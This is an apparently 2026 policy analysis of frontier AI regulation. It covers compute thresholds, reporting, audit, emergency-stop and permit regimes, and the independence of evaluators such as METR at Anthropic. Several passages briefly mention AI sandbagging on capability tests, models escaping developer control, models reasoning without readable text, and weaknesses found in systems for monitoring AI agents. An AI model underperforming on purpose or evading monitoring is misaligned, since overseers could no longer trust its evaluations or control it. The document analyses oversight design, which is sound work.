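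None of the thresholds in the table above counts inference, the compute a model uses when it answers, but a customer who lets a reasoning model work longer often gets better results from the same weights. Before o1, Hooker had drawn on an estimate that improvements made after the main training run could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and took this as a reason to distrust the thresholds. Heim and Koessler drew on the same estimate, but doubted that these improvements would let a model skip several generations and suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten. At the top of the estimated range, a model at the European threshold would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so even that margin would be too small.

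Compute thresholds can also miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's performance with far less compute of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, inference and low-compute fine-tuning as ways in which compute thresholds become less effective. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a student could stay below 10²⁵ FLOP and still fall under the EU AI Act, because the Act also allows regulators to classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators.

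Outsiders have also lost a way to check how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models, estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It does not use this method for reasoning models, because extra inference raises their scores. A compute threshold can still identify the few developers with enough chips to advance the frontier, but it has become much worse at identifying everyone who can match last year's frontier.

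### Lines that depend on judgement

A capability threshold could catch the distilled student and the small specialised model. But an authority cannot use one to decide whether to allow a training run, because there is no model to test until training is under way. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in wording can alter a model's results and that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability. A developer may also choose favourable tests, and a model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Whoever writes the test can change which models are covered by altering a question or a pass mark, and outsiders may not notice, particularly where the test is classified, as the US National Security Agency's is. Anthropic's framework leaves a capability threshold for later, in case dangerous models come to need fewer operations.

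The EU AI Act already uses capability to decide which models pose "systemic risk". A general-purpose model does if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Using more than 10²⁵ operations in training only creates a presumption that it does, which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after considering its parameters, training data, capabilities and users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact. The Commission can therefore cover some models that a compute threshold alone would miss. But the Act doesn't say how to weigh these factors, so the Commission has a good deal of freedom over borderline cases.

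The 2023 US order gave the Commerce Secretary more freedom still, with instructions to define which models had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the default threshold was 10²⁶ operations. An official with this power can respond quickly to a danger nobody foresaw when the law was written, but can also leave out a favoured company or include an unwelcome one.

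The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary must review them at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision and give 180 days' notice of a change. An official therefore could not lower a threshold to cover a small rival of a favoured company, or to keep covering a dangerous capability as it takes less computation to achieve. A year after the example model's release, somebody could reproduce it with 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and only Congress could bring the copy within the law. A better compromise might let an official lower a threshold for a limited period, based on published evidence about a specific capability, with the change lapsing unless the legislature confirms it.

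### Who is covered, and whether that helps incumbents

Epoch AI's list of models estimated at 10²⁵ operations or more runs to about the middle of 2025 and has 33 entries from twelve developers. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Several others have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks are probably below 10²⁵ but cannot rule out.

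Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected total compute spending and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10²⁵ (90% interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10²⁶ (12 to 38). For the end of 2028, the medians are 165 and 81. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (roughly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts count models rather than companies, and they include some models that neither American nor European law would cover.

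Anthropic's financial tests shorten the list considerably. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies covered. It may have missed Nvidia and ByteDance, which are also among Epoch AI's twelve developers and could each plausibly meet the $1 billion spending test.

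When a high threshold first takes effect, it comes closer to favouring challengers than incumbents, despite what critics often say, because the leading companies take on the duties and most of their challengers do not. Anthropic gives this as its reason for limiting the rules to established developers. Its head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", though WIRED thought a handful of well-funded ones could.

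The criticism becomes stronger as the compute threshold gets older. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the $131 million run costs about $68 million after two years and $35 million after four, while the duties attached to 10²⁶ operations stay the same. The threshold therefore reaches smaller companies even if no official lowers it. Tests based on money slow this down, especially if lawmakers adjust them for inflation, as Anthropic proposes for its revenue test. But a successful challenger will exceed them just as it begins to threaten the leaders, which will have had years to build their compliance departments.

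Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that rises with the largest training run. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. It would not cover small companies unless they caught up. However, the leading developer would partly determine who else was covered, because a much larger run by that developer would exempt its rivals' models without making them any safer. And if a model's danger depends on its capabilities rather than its rank, the rule would stop covering older models that were still dangerous.

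Challengers face a more direct risk if a regulator deliberately lowers a threshold. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria for covered developers every year, but does not specify whether the agency may raise or lower them. The framework calls for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overbroad discretion, but it sets no minimum for the revenue threshold. An agency with that authority could cut the threshold from $500 million to $50 million after a scare, and the law would then cover companies that had supported it because it exempted them.

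## Choosing between reporting, audit, emergency stop and permit

A law that covers a developer can require it to report, admit auditors, stop when an official or a judge orders it to, or wait for permission. A reporting law leaves the decision to train or release a model with the developer, while a permit law gives that decision to an official, who can also delay the developer by answering late. The table is ordered from the least official control over who may build to the most.

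| Power | Law or bill | Who decides whether work stops | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | The developer | SB 53 in force since January 2026; RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Required audit | Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Enacted |
| Restriction or recall of models on the market | EU AI Act | European Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
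| Emergency stop by an official | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Secretary | In committee; one of its two authors is rewriting it |
| Stop by court order | Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Private draft, shared with members of Congress |
| Prior permit | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | A new federal department | Introduced in September 2026 |

### Reporting and audit

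California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report them within 72 hours. Neither state can order a company to stop. New York's legislature had voted to bar the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

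The definition of an incident determines how much officials learn. In California, a theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of any theft. This is more useful because officials would hear of the theft while they could still limit the damage.

Anthropic backed the state laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Amodei writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst ones. He warns that requirements of little value could take up 95% of a company's compliance effort. Disclosure would supply the evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than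 prescriptive rules can. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation.

A company can satisfy a reporting law while following a weak plan. Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit, but what an audit achieves depends on what the auditor has to check. The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own plan. The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would report to the developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously, at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although later regulations might.

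### Taking a model off the European market

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer binding commitments. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions.

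A developer doesn't need the Commission's consent to release a model, so a newcomer can enter the market without waiting. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can do little about a dangerous model before its developer releases it. A recall also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### An emergency stop by an official

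The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, so it would reach an investor-funded laboratory that escapes the audit rules. The text introduced in the US House of Representatives sets out the procedure:

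1. **Warning.** A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act on other information.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can issue this on a preliminary determination, before completing a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
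3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but may choose the hearing officer.
4. **Final order.** This requires written findings and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile, unless the court suspends it.

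The Secretary must rescind an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it. An order also covers modified versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company cannot avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one.

A provisional order can last 45 days, during which courts may review it only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets it lapse without making it final, the developer never gets ordinary judicial review. The Secretary has to publish an order only if it is final, although congressional committees receive a copy of a provisional order within three days. An official who wanted to help a company's rivals could therefore use a preliminary determination to delay the company by six weeks. The official could not repeat the order without materially different facts, but six weeks is a serious setback when leading developers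 update their best models every few months.

The definition of the trigger is also ambiguous. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. Such a risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the harm might be years away. Congress could fix this by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

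The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would stop states from imposing their own reporting, auditing and transparency duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue over violations, but one federal department would write the rules. Under the bill's June draft, the audit and transparency duties and the broadest limits on state power would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill has no expiry date.

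LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July and that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote it with Obernolte, is revising it and may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues relay a report that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

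In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give the government a similar power to block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based on unnamed aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had not published a text.

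Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This would protect companies from speculative orders, but it would not prevent the first catastrophe.

### A stop that only a judge can order

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government halt a model's release or use only with a judge's approval. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to seek such an order, from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable risk that the model would soon kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside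 evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused that much harm. But the draft's test is based on risk, so the government could act before such harm occurred. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. Anthropic's test is narrower, mainly because it leaves out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It also leaves out AI systems that speed up AI research and so accelerate the other dangers, a ground Amodei proposed in June.

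Anthropic would benefit from a law that makes its models hard to stop, and the government had issued an order against one of them in June. But the draft would also help smaller competitors. A company that an official dislikes could keep selling its model until the government proved its case, without having to pay for a lawsuit first.

Courts need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. The harder problem is that the judge may have to assess secret and highly technical evidence in that time. If judges respond by demanding more proof than anyone can have before an attack, the emergency stop power will not work in time to prevent one.

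Amodei compares his proposal to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The comparison fits the mandatory tests but not the rules for release. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before an airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, while under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release an AI model unless the government obtained an order against it.

### Permission before training

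Licensing frontier AI gained wide attention on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might include a licence to release a model and perhaps one to train it. They thought licensing suited only the riskiest work and could be too burdensome for the models of the time. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

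Critics objected to licensing for several reasons. At the Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued that government should regulate uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, expected falling training costs to make a licensing rule unenforceable. They also warned that relying on a few licensed models would expose everyone to the same flaws. Howard (2023), replying to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that licensing would concentrate power in the licensed companies.

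Regulating how models are used would not help if a model is stolen or escapes control before it has any customers. The objection about cost has proved stronger, because as training gets cheaper, a licensing agency would have to police thousands of ordinary businesses or give up control of older capabilities. A licence could still delay the first appearance of a capability, which may be enough if defenders use the time. Howard's objection is the hardest to answer, because even an honest agency would decide who may hold the technology.

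Later bills moved toward testing. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed that the Energy Department evaluate the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refused, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Altman had already changed his mind by then, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The 2026 version of the permit comes from politicians who want to stop what the leading companies are trying to build, whereas in 2023 critics could dismiss the permit as something the leading company wanted for its own protection.

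Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet-level department has written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Sanders's office argues that the bill holds companies to their own promises, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards.

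After the pause, developers would need the department's permission to work on advanced AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) explains that the department's secretary would define "advanced" and could adjust the definition as the technology changed. Developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their computer systems and data centres. Like the Commerce Secretary's power under the 2023 executive order, this power would let one official update the definition as training costs fell, but also choose which companies it covered.

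The permanent ban has a similar problem. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day they introduced the bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban might cover a product already on sale, in which case the department would have to supervise its destruction.

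The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the department was running and had written its rules. A president could therefore prolong it by failing to nominate a secretary, and the Senate could do so by refusing to confirm one. If companies could keep selling their existing models during the pause, it would also protect the current leaders from competitors that needed to train a better model to overtake them.

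Some House Democrats, including Ro Khanna and Yassamin Ansari, support the bill, but Wilkins doubts whether the party's moderates will back it. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire with this Congress unless it passes first.

### Three cases

A designer can compare these powers by asking how each would apply to three situations.

| Power | Dangerous model still in internal use | Safe model from a company officials dislike | Developer that ignores the rule |
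|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting (SB 53, RAISE) | Officials may learn of it but cannot stop it | The company can release it | California can seek up to $1 million per violation; New York up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Audit | An auditor may find it and recommend changes | The company can release it, though a hostile audit could hurt its reputation | The state can penalise it, but the model stays in use |
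| EU AI Act | Largely outside the Commission's power until the model reaches the market | The company can release it; the Commission may investigate and later restrict it | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary can halt its use or further training | The Secretary can stop it for up to 45 days before a court can review the order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
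| Anthropic's draft | A judge can halt its use, if the law defines "use" to include internal work | The company can sell it until the government persuades a judge | The judge can punish it for contempt of court |
| Permit | The department can refuse permission before the model exists | The department can refuse or simply not answer | Up to 20 years in prison, a "corporate death penalty" for the company and 10-year bans from the industry |

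Officials can't order a developer to stop using a model internally if they don't know about the model. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers send the Commerce Department a summary of internal risks every three months or so. A model could become dangerous and leak between two summaries. Only the very largest developers would have a verification organisation with continuing access, so a smaller developer could use a dangerous model for weeks without any outsider knowing. A permit law has the same weakness, because a developer willing to train in secret won't apply for a permit. Officials would need information from chip suppliers, cloud companies or whistleblowers to catch it.

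A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets California's $500 million revenue threshold. A company that expects to earn billions from being first could treat it as a cost of doing business. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could be fined up to $3.65 billion a year for a single continuing violation of an emergency order, and its managers could go to prison. The threat of dissolution would be a stronger deterrent, but dissolution may be too severe to use against a company with millions of customers. Courts and officials are more likely to impose a penalty that doesn't destroy services the public relies on.

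### When permission is worth the delay

The main argument for a permit is that some harms are irreversible. A government cannot recall published weights or a released pathogen. An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and acts before the harm occurs. The argument against a permit is that every developer has to wait, including those with harmless models, and each wait gives officials influence over who succeeds.

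Suppose that a share q of covered models are dangerous, and that each dangerous model causes harm worth L if nobody stops it. Let a permit system stop such a model in time with probability s₁, and an emergency power with probability s₂. If reviewing a model before release costs D in delay, a permit is worth having when:

q × L × (s₁ − s₂) > D

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 models is dangerous, that a permit stops 80% of them in time and an emergency order 30%, and that the average permit delay costs developers and users $100 million. If a dangerous model does $1 billion of harm, the amount in the American bills, the permit prevents an expected $5 million more damage per model than the emergency order but costs twenty times that. The permit breaks even at $20 billion of harm. It would easily be worth the delay to prevent a pandemic that killed millions, but not to prevent most cyberattacks.

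D should also include the cost of lost competition when officials wrongly refuse or delay a company. That cost is hard to estimate and could be large. The advantage of a permit shrinks as emergency powers improve. If officials could stop 70% of dangerous models in time without a permit, the permit would break even only at $100 billion.

A small change to the FRONTIER Act could raise that figure. As introduced, the Act lets a developer publish its report on a new model at the moment of release, so an emergency order may come too late if the release includes the weights. A fixed notice period would give officials time to act without letting them delay a release by not responding. American merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, then can proceed unless officials ask for more information or a court stops them. Those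 requests can extend the wait by months, so an AI law would need to limit them.

For most frontier models, a short notice period combined with an emergency stop that a court must quickly confirm seems better than a permit. The notice period would delay every company equally, and an official could not keep a newcomer out by doing nothing. The case for a permit is stronger where training itself could cause a catastrophe, because notice before release would come too late. Congress could require permits only for training runs that meet a published capability or compute test, and require the agency to approve or refuse each application by a fixed date, with reasons that a court can review.

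## Choosing evaluators and dividing the decision

Before anyone can refuse a permit or order a stop, an evaluator has to produce evidence of what the model can do, for instance by testing whether it can break into a bank's network without human help. Somebody then judges that evidence against a standard, such as a rule that no released model may have this ability. Finally, somebody with legal power decides whether to impose a consequence, such as a delay or a fine.

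One agency could run the tests, judge whether they are good enough, and decide whether to halt a model, and this would probably be quicker. But if new evidence suggested that a model it had halted was harmless, the agency would have little reason to investigate, because it might then have to announce that it had delayed the company by, say, six weeks for nothing. It could also choose a test after learning whose model would fail it. And a company's engineers will say less to an inspector who can shut down their project. American aviation law splits the work for similar reasons. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s because its investigations might find fault with the department's own regulators.

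David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, objected in August 2026 to a proposed AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him complaining that the regulator would both test and approve models before release. He expects a queue like the one at a motor-vehicle office, and then regulatory capture. Giving testing and approval to separate bodies would help with capture, but it might lengthen the queue because each hand-over takes time.

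The FRONTIER Act only partly separates testing from issuing orders, because the Commerce Secretary could issue an order based on evidence from the department's own testing institute. Anthropic's draft bill separates them further by leaving the order to a judge.

Without such a law, the developer does most of the work in all three jobs itself. Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models, applies its own policy and decides what to do. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI systems that do AI research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey whose sample and questions could reveal little about the overall risk. METR could publish that opinion but could not make Anthropic act on it.

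### Who could do the evaluating

| Evaluator | Who usually pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks | Ministers control its budget and leadership |
| Non-profit, such as METR | Donors | Loses no fee by criticising a developer | Needs the developer's permission to look |
| Commercial auditor | The developer | Can hire many people quickly | Wants to keep the client |
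| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer | The government can revoke a verifier's licence | Developers may pick the most lenient |

The idea of competing licensed verifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests that a government department might never find. The government would monitor the regulators' results and revoke the licence of any that fell short.

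The plan depends on the government noticing a lax regulator before a disaster happens. It also needs enough customers. If a law covers only the five companies that would probably fall under Anthropic's framework, three competing verifiers would average fewer than two clients each. A verifier that failed a client's model could lose that client, and with it half its income or more.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a remedy, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and spot-checked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring what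 a frontier model might do. The experiment also changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself, but a regulator could adopt all the changes.

Two California bills address parts of this problem. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Under its 2025 text, developers of certified models would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that lost its independence or whose certified model caused serious harm. The legal protection gives developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it also makes lenient certifiers more attractive and would make it harder for people injured by a wrongly certified model to win compensation.

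As written in 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and the public could report misconduct to the agency. A register makes dishonest auditors easier to trace, but enrolment doesn't show that an auditor can test a frontier model.

At the federal level there is only a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary and lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among its terms. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising Reuters, notes that the accord gives no clear instructions for carrying out the independent checks. A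 company could therefore keep the promise by hiring a friendly auditor for a narrow task.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators in September 2026, as the first step of a plan to slow frontier development, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can observe a model's training, ask an engineer about an odd result and check whether a promised safeguard is running, while evaluators who test a finished model from outside see only what the company gives them.

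Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture protects a valuable secret, but it could also hide something that matters for safety, such as a design that lets a model reason without leaving readable text.

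Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, is at the lowest level and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR, at the top level, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that they defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

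Those terms are better than the ones evaluators were offered shortly before. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, citing unnamed people, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

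A ban on working at two laboratories at once would protect trade secrets, but it would also stop an evaluator from noticing that one company's safeguards are much worse than another's. A waiting period between assignments might protect most of the same secrets while interfering less with such comparisons. Company observers in staff interviews are harder to justify, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager with a colleague listening. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked for private staff interviews.

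### What access has produced so far

METR's report of 5 November is the best test yet of how much an outside evaluator can learn and report publicly. Its researchers spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that much of the gain came from AI itself. They also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found a discrepancy that nobody could have discovered from outside. The public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to METR's findings in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

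However, readers cannot check much of it. In an explanation that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR says it could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this too. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He adds that this review began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

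His second reason is serious and would justify keeping the details from rivals, but it doesn't explain why a second evaluator or a government official with a duty of secrecy should not see them. Letting either of them check the redacted evidence would reduce the public's dependence on METR without publishing the details.

A right to publish also doesn't oblige an evaluator to report. The FRONTIER Act would impose a duty to report on its verification organisations, but no such law yet applies to embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

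### Who pays them and who can dismiss them

The Accenture partnership is a commercial contract that is not exclusive for either company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic will pay for this directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. This figure is a spending forecast, not a fee. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and that it will try different arrangements until then.

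On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on minimum conditions for independence, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to Accenture's corporate clients. A harsh evaluation could therefore damage a product that Accenture helps to sell.

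Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public agency, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises the same concern about staffing in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, warning that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

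Small teams can still find flaws. METR lists a three-week exercise in March in which one employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in October with a colleague from Redwood Research. But to justify releasing a model, evaluators would have to vouch for the whole company, which takes far more people than finding flaws in one system. A fixed term would help protect evaluators from dismissal, as would a rule that a company ending an evaluator's access early must publish its reasons and let the evaluator reply.

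### The dispute over METR's independence

On 14 September, two days after Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that METR was on Anthropic's payroll. Bass (2026) says that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares now worth over $7.7 billion into a foundation, Good Ventures, which supports the organisations that fund METR. He argues that METR therefore cannot risk hurting Anthropic.

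Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* does not verify the claim but reports where the figures come from. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. Multiplying the two gives $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is an upper limit. Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, but it groups private investments into general categories that could include such a stake. Moskovitz replied that all his shares are in his foundation and don't benefit him personally. Bass's chain also includes the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, but Alexander Berger, who runs it, replied that the shares did not go there.

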